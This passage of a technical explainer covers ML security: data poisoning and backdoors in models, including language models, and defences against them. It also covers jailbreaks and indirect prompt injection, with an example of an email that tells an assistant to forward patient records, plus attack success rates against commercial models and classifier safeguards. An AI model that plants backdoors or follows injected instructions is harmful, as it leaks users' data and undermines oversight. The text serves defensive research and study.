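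Random tokens are also easy to recognise, and a careful attacker would choose something less obvious. Souly and colleagues cite an attack by Bouaziz and co-workers that teaches a model to give a particular response without including that response in the training data. A filter that searches for harmful responses would not detect this attack.

The study covers only simple backdoors. It also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards, so it doesn't prove that 250 documents could compromise a finished chatbot. But it does show that a model isn't necessarily safe just because only a tiny percentage of its training data is poisoned.

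### Deep Partition Aggregation

Some training methods limit the damage from records that no filter has caught. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a proof of this kind. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute a number from the contents of each record and use it to assign the record to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Run all k models on a new input and return the class with the most votes.

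Each record's group depends only on the record itself, so adding or removing one record doesn't move any others to a different group. Training must also be deterministic. Adding or removing one record can then change only one vote, as in PATE.

Suppose 50,000 records are split among 250 models, so that each model trains on about 200. For one image, 150 models vote "frog", 90 vote "ship" and 10 vote for other classes. In the worst case, each record an attacker adds or removes switches one vote from "frog" to "ship", which narrows the lead of 60 by two. Thirty such changes tie the vote at 120 each, and the tie goes to the class with the lower number. The guarantee therefore covers 30 changes if "frog" has the lower number and 29 if it doesn't, or about 0.06% of the data. It covers only about 15 altered records, because altering a record counts as one removal and one insertion.

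The proof holds whatever the poisoned records look like. It also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). For example, a hat or a tennis ball that misleads models trained on clean data would still mislead the vote.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. On CIFAR-10 with 250 models, a single model was right 35.17% of the time and the vote 55.65% of the time. Half of the test images were classified correctly with a guarantee against five insertions or removals, so the lead of 60 in the example is much larger than usual. With 50 models, the vote was right 70.16% of the time and the guarantee for half of the images rose to nine insertions or removals. Training all 250 models would take about two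 and a half hours on one graphics card, which is practical for small images. Training that many large language models would be impractical, and a guarantee against 250 documents would need at least 500.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and each uses only the labels in its own group. With 250 models, this version reached 90.33% accuracy, and half of the test images had a guarantee against 124 changed labels.

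A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean records to classify an input correctly, a dataset of N records can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the fewest records. Starting each model from public pretrained weights could reduce the number needed, but the owner would have to trust the public data.

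### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

The limit that differential privacy places on each record's influence applies to planted records too. As with a secret that appears in k records, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε when an attacker changes k records, so the probability of any outcome can rise by at most a factor of e^(kε) (ignoring δ):

$$\Pr[\text{outcome with } k \text{ poisons}]\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome without them}]$$

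Suppose clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that calls a certain dangerous mole harmless. At ε = 1, one poisoned record can raise this chance to at most 0.27%, and three can raise it to at most about 2%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker. With ten, the bound is about 22,000 times the original chance. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, the bound would give no protection against 250 poisoned documents, because the multiplier would be at least e^500.

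In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this to show that an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records to make an outcome τ times as likely. Raising the clinic's risk from 0.1% to 100% would therefore take at least 7 records at ε = 1 and at least 70 at ε = 0.1, although an ε that small would probably ruin the classifier. They also proved that the δ weakens the protection, because a finite number of poisoned records might then make the attacker's success certain, which is impossible without the δ.

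In experiments, attacks on two simple kinds of private learner succeeded once the attacker could change enough records, but they needed to change more records than the theory requires. DP-SGD also tends to resist poisoning better in practice than its formal limit implies. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are unusually long and point in a different direction from those of clean records. Clipping shortens these gradients, and the noise makes the difference in direction matter less. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that some settings of DP-SGD halved the success of a targeted attack and reduced the model's accuracy by about a tenth.

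It's unclear how much of this benefit comes from privacy. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) found that existing poisoning attacks worked poorly even against training that clipped gradients but added no noise, and so had no privacy guarantee. The paper also presented a new attack that worked better against clipping. According to *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023), Jagielski and Oprea argued that the robustness may come from settings other than the noise. An owner who worries only about poisoning could try clipping without noise to keep more accuracy, but this would probably stop mainly attacks that produce large gradients.

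### Inspecting the model and reconstructing the trigger

The owner of a trained model can look for a backdoor directly. For each class, Neural Cleanse, the first method to reconstruct triggers, searches for a small change that makes the model assign images from all the other classes to that class. The search uses gradients, much like an evasion attack, but it looks for one pattern that works on many images. Suppose that nine of ten classes need a patch of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 9. The tenth class is probably the target of a backdoor, and the 9-pixel patch is a good guess at its trigger.

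This method needs some clean images and assumes that the trigger is small and stays the same from image to image. Vassilev and colleagues list many triggers that don't fit this assumption, including patterns that move around, patterns that change with the input, and reflections that cover much of the picture. The method can also mistake natural features for triggers. For example, if it searches for the easiest way to make the model classify any picture as a deer, it may well find antlers.

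Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. It works for text and speech as well as images, but the owner first has to train thousands of example models. Most inspection methods also still assume fixed triggers.

No inspection can rule out every backdoor if the attacker trained the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like one trained honestly, yet lets anyone with a secret key change its answer by slightly altering the input. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure isn't enough, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers that the procedure uses. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this work to networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights.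 Someone who only plants records in the training data can't use these methods, because they require control of the training process, so they matter most to an owner who bought the model from a supplier.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and retraining

Pruning removes parts of the network that seem to serve only the backdoor. The owner runs the model on clean images and deletes the internal units that stay almost inactive. These should include the units that respond to the trigger, since clean images don't contain it. The method fails if the units that respond to the trigger also respond to ordinary features, and an attacker who controls training can arrange that.

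Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data. If the owner has reconstructed the trigger, they can also include correctly labeled images that contain it, so that the model learns to ignore it. Otherwise, the owner has to hope that the backdoor fades, but attackers have designed some backdoors to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers.

Souly and colleagues measured this fading in a language model with 6.9 billion weights and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. After at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, the trigger worked less often, but how fast it weakened depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the earlier data. One model's backdoor weakened faster than another's at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. An owner therefore can't tell in advance how much clean training is enough.

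Retraining from clean starting weights removes whatever the old weights contain, but the backdoor returns if the poisoned records are still in the data. An owner who has seen an attack succeed can use poison forensics, described by Vassilev and colleagues, to trace the attack back to the training records responsible for it.

An older copy of the data can also help. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all involved systems that kept learning from new data after release. The owner of such a system can return to a version from before the attack and check new records before training on them.

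Suppose a small blue sticker made the clinic's classifier output "no action needed". The clinic could search its 50,000 photographs for the sticker and trace the matches to their source. If they all came from one outside supplier, the safest remedy would be to drop everything from that supplier, including the photographs that look normal, and retrain from public weights.

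## Hardening language models against hostile text

Clean training data doesn't protect a language model from hostile text that arrives while the model is in use. Such text is an evasion attack, like the pixel changes that fooled the clinic's classifier, and developers again respond with adversarial training. But the min-max objective requires a limited set of changes to each input and a practical way to search that set, and both are difficult to achieve with text.

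An attacker can shift an image's pixel values slightly in the direction of the loss gradient, but has to change text by swapping whole tokens, because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a text of 100 tokens allows about 10 million one-token swaps, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which of them raises the loss most.

No norm measures how much an edit changes a text's meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not send the file" reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it changes every word. An attacker who writes to a chatbot usually has no original text to stay close to, and can send anything that fits into the model's input. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

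### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to try to get output that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user puts hostile instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads while it works for the user.

Suppose the clinic's assistant can read and send email, and a receptionist asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One message contains an instruction to forward patients' records to an outside address. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does little against this, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request. The model has to recognise that the instruction came from the wrong person, and current models don't reliably separate instructions from the text they process. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better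 are sometimes easier to attack.

### Training on texts, embeddings or activations

The most direct form of adversarial training uses real attack texts. The developer runs a search or an automated attacker against the model, pairs each successful text with the response the model should have given, and trains on the pairs. Somebody could send these texts in practice, but they take a lot of computation to find. In Shi and colleagues' tests, building one text that worked across many conversations took between 540 and about 125,000 queries. The model also trains only against the kinds of text that the search produces.

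Training on embeddings avoids the search. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed in small steps. PGD therefore works on embeddings much as it does on pixels, with an L2 limit r. If PGD takes one step and the model also trains on the clean text, each update takes about as much compute as eight forward passes, compared with three in ordinary training. But a perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so the model trains against inputs that nobody can type. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) cites earlier work in which this training made chatbots more robust to several kinds of attack but worse at their ordinary tasks.

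Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on to one another. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides the network into a first part f, which turns a text x into activations, and a second part g, which turns those into an answer. The objective is then

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le r} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

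where y is the desired answer and PGD searches for δ. The appeal is that any successful jailbreak, however the attacker words it, has to change the activations in order to change the answer. Training on activations might therefore cover texts that nobody has found yet.

Each attack step reruns only g, so the computation is modest, but the method needs more data. In most cases, the trainer needs a harmful and a harmless answer to every prompt, plus a set of benign examples. Choosing r is also hard. A large δ could make a harmless question look like a dangerous one inside the network, and training on it would presumably teach the model to refuse harmless questions.

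### Robustness to edits and robustness to insertions

Tamber and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of hostile text protects against others. They used models that score text. A retriever finds passages that match a query, a reranker sorts the best of them more carefully, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to get higher ratings. It is easy to tell when an attack on these models has succeeded, because a text scores higher than it should, whereas somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

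Three of the attacks edited an existing text, using simple edits such as misspellings and repeated words, token swaps guided by the gradient, and swaps that a language model proposed as natural in context. The other two inserted new text, either an unrelated sentence or the search query. The editing attacks used up to 512 steps and 256 candidates per step.

The training methods mostly mirrored the attacks. One used simple edits, one used gradient-guided swaps, one used inserted text and one used PGD on embeddings. A fifth taught the model to give paraphrases similar scores. For edits and inserted sentences, the team added a penalty to the loss whenever the altered text scored higher than the original:

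$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\ s_{\text{altered}}-s_{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

The penalty is 0.25w if an edit raises a score from 2.0 to 2.5, and zero if the edit lowers the score. A combined method used everything except paraphrases.

The table gives the results for rerankers. For the edits, it shows the average number of steps an attack needed, counting failures as 512, so higher is better. For the insertions, it shows how often they succeeded.

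| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| PGD on embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Insertions | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
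| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% | 62.3 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Training on gradient-guided swaps nearly tripled the number of steps those swaps needed but did not help against inserted sentences. Training on insertions nearly eliminated successful insertions but made all three kinds of edit slightly easier. Swap training likely failed against insertions because it teaches the model to keep its score steady when a few tokens change, while an inserted sentence leaves every original token in place.

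Training against one type of attack sometimes helped against another. In reward models, training on insertions raised the number of gradient-guided swaps needed from 94 to 142, while PGD on embeddings raised it to 123. In retrievers, PGD slightly reduced the success rate of inserted sentences, from 31.2% to 28.2%, while training on insertions reduced it to 10.2%.

The combined reranker was nearly as robust as the best specialist in every column, and its ranking quality was slightly higher than with ordinary training. It was still far from secure, since gradient-guided swaps eventually succeeded against it 94.5% of the time. The attack budget was deliberately large, because smaller ones made the models look safer than they were.

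Hardened reward models also helped with training chatbots, which tend to exploit any weakness in the model that scores them. An AI judge rated the resulting chatbots better than those trained with ordinary reward models in about 46% of comparisons and worse in 39–43%.

The sentences inserted in this study were irrelevant text with no commands, so the results don't directly measure prompt injection. They do show that a developer who has trained a model only on edits shouldn't assume it has any protection against insertions.

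### Google's hardening of Gemini

Shi and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect injection. Their attacker can plant text in material that the model retrieves but can't see the user's conversation. The goal is to make the model send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. To build the training data, the team took three steps:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and holds invented private data.
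2. Run automated attacks on the model and place the successful texts in the material it retrieves.
3. Generate correct responses, which complete the user's task and ignore the injected instruction. The team got these by adding a warning to the prompt and discarding any response that still followed the attacker.

The team then fine-tuned the model on the results and added reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the third step. The table shows how often the best text from each of three automated attacks obtained a passport number in new conversations. Because the attacks were adaptive, the team ran them again from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

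| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by 47 points on average, but much of that drop came from Beam Search, whose texts contain random tokens. For TAP and Actor-Critic, which write readable sentences, the average drop was 29 points. With the calendar tool, TAP still succeeded almost as often as before. The team suspects that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more susceptible to readable instructions, which offset part of the gain from training.

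An easier test would not have shown this. When the team reused 1,799 prompts with attacks built for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though those prompts also involved tools that were not in the training data. More generally, tests in 2025 showed that published prompt defences that did well against fixed attacks often failed against attacks adapted to them.

The training did not noticeably reduce general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard. But Shi and colleagues say that training alone is not enough and rely on other layers, from the application down to the hardware, for the rest. One such layer is a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private data. In the calendar test with this warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, so most of the protection came from the warning. The warning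 can also get in the way, because users sometimes want the model to pass on private data, for example to book a flight.

### An attacker that keeps learning

Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trains to attack a group of defender models while they train too, so both sides improve together. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they can't earn it by refusing everything. This training took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

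OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its released models since GPT-5.3. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, the model fails one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Refusals of legitimate requests did not increase.

An outside test of indirect injection shows almost no improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, and the rate fell only from 20.8% to 20.0%, according to Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that attacks through tools and outside content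 succeeded more often than direct ones. OpenAI reports scores above 97% on several tests of indirect injection, so the result depends heavily on which attacks the tester uses.

### Injection figures from 2026

Anthropic's card gives unusually detailed figures. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models with extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before answering.

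| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can give very different impressions. In coding without safeguards, fewer than 1% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The coding figures may also be too favourable, because the automated attacker had practised on earlier models. Gemini 2.5 looked much safer against attacks built for its predecessor than against new ones. In the computer test, by contrast, the attacker practised directly on the test cases.

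Robustness in one setting is a poor predictor of robustness in another. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 ran without safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts succeeded in coding and 29.7% in browsing. VentureBeat reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. No attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

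No browser attacks succeeded, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result applies only with safeguards that check incoming material and block dangerous actions. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. Anthropic wrote of an earlier browser agent that a 1% rate is still a meaningful risk.

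iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports newer figures from Gray Swan's public tracker. Within 15 attacks, injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models came close behind Gemini, and open-weight models generally did worse. The choice of model may therefore matter more for deployers than any single remedy they could add.

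### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and put separate classifiers around it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic to block jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, used a language model to generate examples of both, and varied the examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They trained an input classifier, which checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which scores the answer after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the constitution and generates new training data.

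The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far more requests than later versions. A more practical version, which these people did not attack, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

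Later testing found attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This required 50% more computation, so they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already computes. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with the classifier's. In the table, a serious jailbreak means one that got detailed answers to more than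 five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

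The savings in computation are large and convincing, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. They also report that outside experts, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, meaning jailbreaks that work on most forbidden questions in a field.

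Independent testing suggests good safeguards at least make jailbreaks expensive. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports on 1,500 attacks per model, assembled from publicly known techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200. FAR.AI calls its test a floor because a determined attacker would also invent new techniques.

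Attackers can also do better by continuing the conversation after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models in which this raised the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% with a single prompt to 73%, and against GPT-5.4 from a few per cent to nearly 25%. The rate fell for Amazon's Nova models, so single-prompt tests can also rank models in the wrong order.

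A classifier trained to recognise weapons questions won't detect an injected instruction to forward an email. Detecting injections requires separate classifiers, such as those from Meta, which VentureBeat says cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. That benchmark is fixed, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often. For the clinic's assistant, a simple rule in the email software would be more dependable. If the software sends messages only to addresses that the receptionist has approved, an injected instruction can't send the records to a stranger, even if the model follows it.

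## Combining remedies in one model

A deployed model faces several kinds of attack, and most remedies protect against only one. The clinic's classifier failed tests for evasion and membership inference. No single remedy addresses both, so the obvious response is to apply two.

The law may soon require this. Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, systems that the Act classes as high-risk need measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, so it probably applies to a diagnostic tool like the clinic's. Article 15 doesn't specify which remedies to use or how to make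 them work together.

Adding one remedy can weaken or undo another. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) sorted defences into eight types and found no research on 14 of the 28 possible pairs.

### Adversarial training can expose training records

The clinic needs both adversarial training and differential privacy, which is one of the better-studied pairs. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference against models trained with six defences against evasion. All six defences, three of them forms of adversarial training and three that prepared the network for formal verification, made membership inference easier.

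They measured this by the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%, so the clinic's tester, at 68%, had an advantage of 36 points. Compared with ordinary training, the defences multiplied the advantage by up to 4.5 on a set of face photographs, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

A very simple attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a picture correctly, shows part of the effect. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 99% accurate on its training images and 87% on test images, while an ordinary model reached 100% and 95%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack is right 56% of the time against the adversarially trained model and 52.5% against the ordinary one. Song and colleagues also designed stronger attacks that use the model's classifications of adversarial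 examples made from the record in question.

Adversarial training teaches a model to give a stable answer in a whole region around each training image, so each image affects more of the model's behaviour. The model may be less stable around new images, and an attacker can use this difference to infer which images were in the training set. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) found in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* that the difference grew during training on CIFAR-10. After about 100 epochs, their adversarially trained network leaked more than an undefended one. On Fashion-MNIST it leaked less, probably because it had not begun to overfit. Early stopping, the usual remedy for robust overfitting, should therefore reduce the leakage too, though without any guarantee.

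### Training with both at once

To guarantee privacy, the trainer can run adversarial training inside DP-SGD. Bu, Li and Zhao proposed one such method, DP-Adv, which Thakkar and colleagues later tested. After drawing a batch, the trainer attacks each record with PGD, using the current weights, and replaces the record with the altered copy. The trainer then clips the gradients, adds noise and updates the weights as in ordinary DP-SGD.

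The attack uses the private photograph without adding noise, and over many epochs it produces many altered copies of it. Together, these copies do not seem to reveal more than ε allows, although reviewers of the original proposal worried that they might. Each copy depends only on its own record and on the current weights, whose privacy loss the accountant has already counted. A record can still contribute at most C to a step, and the accountant adds up the steps as usual.

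The calculation would fail if the trainer put ten altered copies of each photograph into a batch and clipped them separately, because one photograph could then contribute 10C. Duddu and colleagues describe a related method in which Wu and co-workers avoid this by averaging the gradients of a record's copies before clipping.

The table gives the results for a four-layer network. The privacy budget was ε = 3 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 on the other two datasets.

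| Dataset | r | Private training, clean | Adversarial training, clean / robust | Both, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 94.67% | 99.11% / 94.59% | 94.70% / 73.15% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 81.85% | 85.72% / 76.71% | 72.50% / 46.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.62% | 65.97% / 33.69% | 43.08% / 24.37% |

On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to private training lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points, and the combination's robust accuracy was nine points lower than with adversarial training alone. On MNIST, clean accuracy held steady but robust accuracy fell by 21 points, so even on an easy task, robustness can drop sharply when clean accuracy does not.

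Membership inference did no better than guessing against either the combined CIFAR-10 model or the model with private training alone. Attacks on individual classes succeeded between 50% and 52% of the time. This is weak evidence of privacy because it comes from one type of attack on a small network that gets more than half of its test images wrong, and so has not learned much that could leak. Thakkar and colleagues call for a rigorous privacy analysis. The DP-SGD proof still applies to the combined model, which is a better reason to trust its privacy.

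*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier method that makes the training data private, then builds adversarial examples from the result. The method also aims to certify robustness. DP-Adv reportedly gives higher clean and robust accuracy than this method.

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, found that private training makes a robust model even harder to learn. A linear classifier shows one way this can happen. Suppose it has 3,072 weights that ought to be zero, and the training noise leaves each with a random error of about 0.01 (invented figures). On an ordinary image, most of these errors cancel, and the score changes by about 0.3. An L∞ attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each input value so that the errors all push the score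 the same way. At r = 8/255, that moves the score by about 0.77.

The attacker's gain grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the change on ordinary images grows only with the square root of that number. Noise that is tolerable for clean accuracy can therefore seriously reduce robust accuracy. Hayes and colleagues also found that the perturbation size and the clipping threshold both increase the curvature of the loss, which tends to mean worse results on new data.

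### Where the results disagree

Some of the findings that seem to conflict are compatible. Thakkar's team found that the combined model preserved privacy, Hayes's team found that it was hard to train, and the table suggests that both are right. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised leakage in one study and lowered it in the other. Both results can be right if leakage depends mainly on how much the model has overfitted.

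Researchers disagree mainly about how differentially private training affects robustness without adversarial training. Boenisch and co-workers reported in 2021 that private models were less robust than ordinary ones and that some settings masked the gradients. Zhang and Bu found in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) that well-chosen settings made some private models robust. Duddu and colleagues reported that starting from public data also helps.

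In both findings, the outcome depends on settings such as the clipping threshold and the amount of noise, but the conclusions differ on whether an owner should expect good settings or bad ones. Neither finding lets an owner infer a private model's robustness from its ε, so the owner has to measure it. Because of gradient masking, the measurement should include attacks that don't use gradients.

### Reconstructing faces

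Another privacy attack, model inversion, tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, October 2026) studies this attack on networks that recognise people from photographs. The attacker has the network's weights and a separate model that generates faces. The attacker generates a face and uses the network's gradients to adjust it until the network identifies it as the target. An independent face classifier then checks whether the result looks like that person.

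Torp and colleagues had found that a model's clean and robust accuracy almost perfectly predicted its leakage, with more robust models leaking more. But they had used only three privacy defences, and newer ones seemed to protect privacy without reducing robustness. Smith and colleagues suspected that the attack was failing for technical reasons, so they changed its loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, its success rates rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59, with the largest increases against the defences reported to protect privacy best.

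They also judged the images from the original attack with a second face classifier, which they had trained adversarially. The table shows how often a reconstructed face passed as the targeted person.

| Target network's training | Original attack | Strongest attack | Original attack, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, smaller r | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
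| Adversarial, larger r | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| NegLS, a privacy defence | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| AT-AT, which deliberately lowers robustness | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Adversarial training appears to be a modest privacy defence under the first judge but a serious leak under the second. Smith and colleagues don't treat either result as the truth. Robust networks rely more on features that people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and an ordinary judge may fail to detect these in a reconstruction. But the second judge was trained in the same way as the networks it scored highest, so its scores may be biased towards them. Asking people whether they recognise the faces would be a better test.

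With the stronger attacks and the second judge, robustness better predicted leakage for defences not used to fit the relationship. The pseudo-R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect prediction, rose from 0.598 to 0.740. This supports the idea that many privacy defences work by making a network rely on features that an attacker can't turn into a recognisable face and that a small perturbation can reverse.

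The study did not include DP-SGD, which doesn't favour one kind of feature over another, so it is unknown whether DP-SGD avoids the trade-off. A guarantee for single photographs would also be weak here, because a face recogniser learns each person as a class from many photographs. This attack is less of a risk for the clinic, because its two classes each contain thousands of patients. A reconstruction would probably show a typical suspicious mole rather than a particular person's skin.

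### Two causes of conflict

According to Duddu and colleagues, defences conflict for two main reasons. One defence may rely on a weakness that another removes, or a later defence may overwrite the changes an earlier one made.

A remedy against backdoors is likely to remove a watermark that is itself a backdoor. A model's owner may plant such a watermark, with a small white patch as its trigger, to help prove that a rival has copied the model. If the rival's model responds to the same patch, it is probably a copy. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, the watermark worked on 99.9% of marked images before the model was fine-tuned on clean data and on 10.2% afterward, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

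Adversarial training and DP-SGD can also suppress watermarks of this kind, although neither is designed to. But in an earlier study, watermarks made of small changes spread over the image survived DP-SGD, apparently because the marked images were not outliers. Other watermarks survive adversarial training if their changes are larger than the r used in training.

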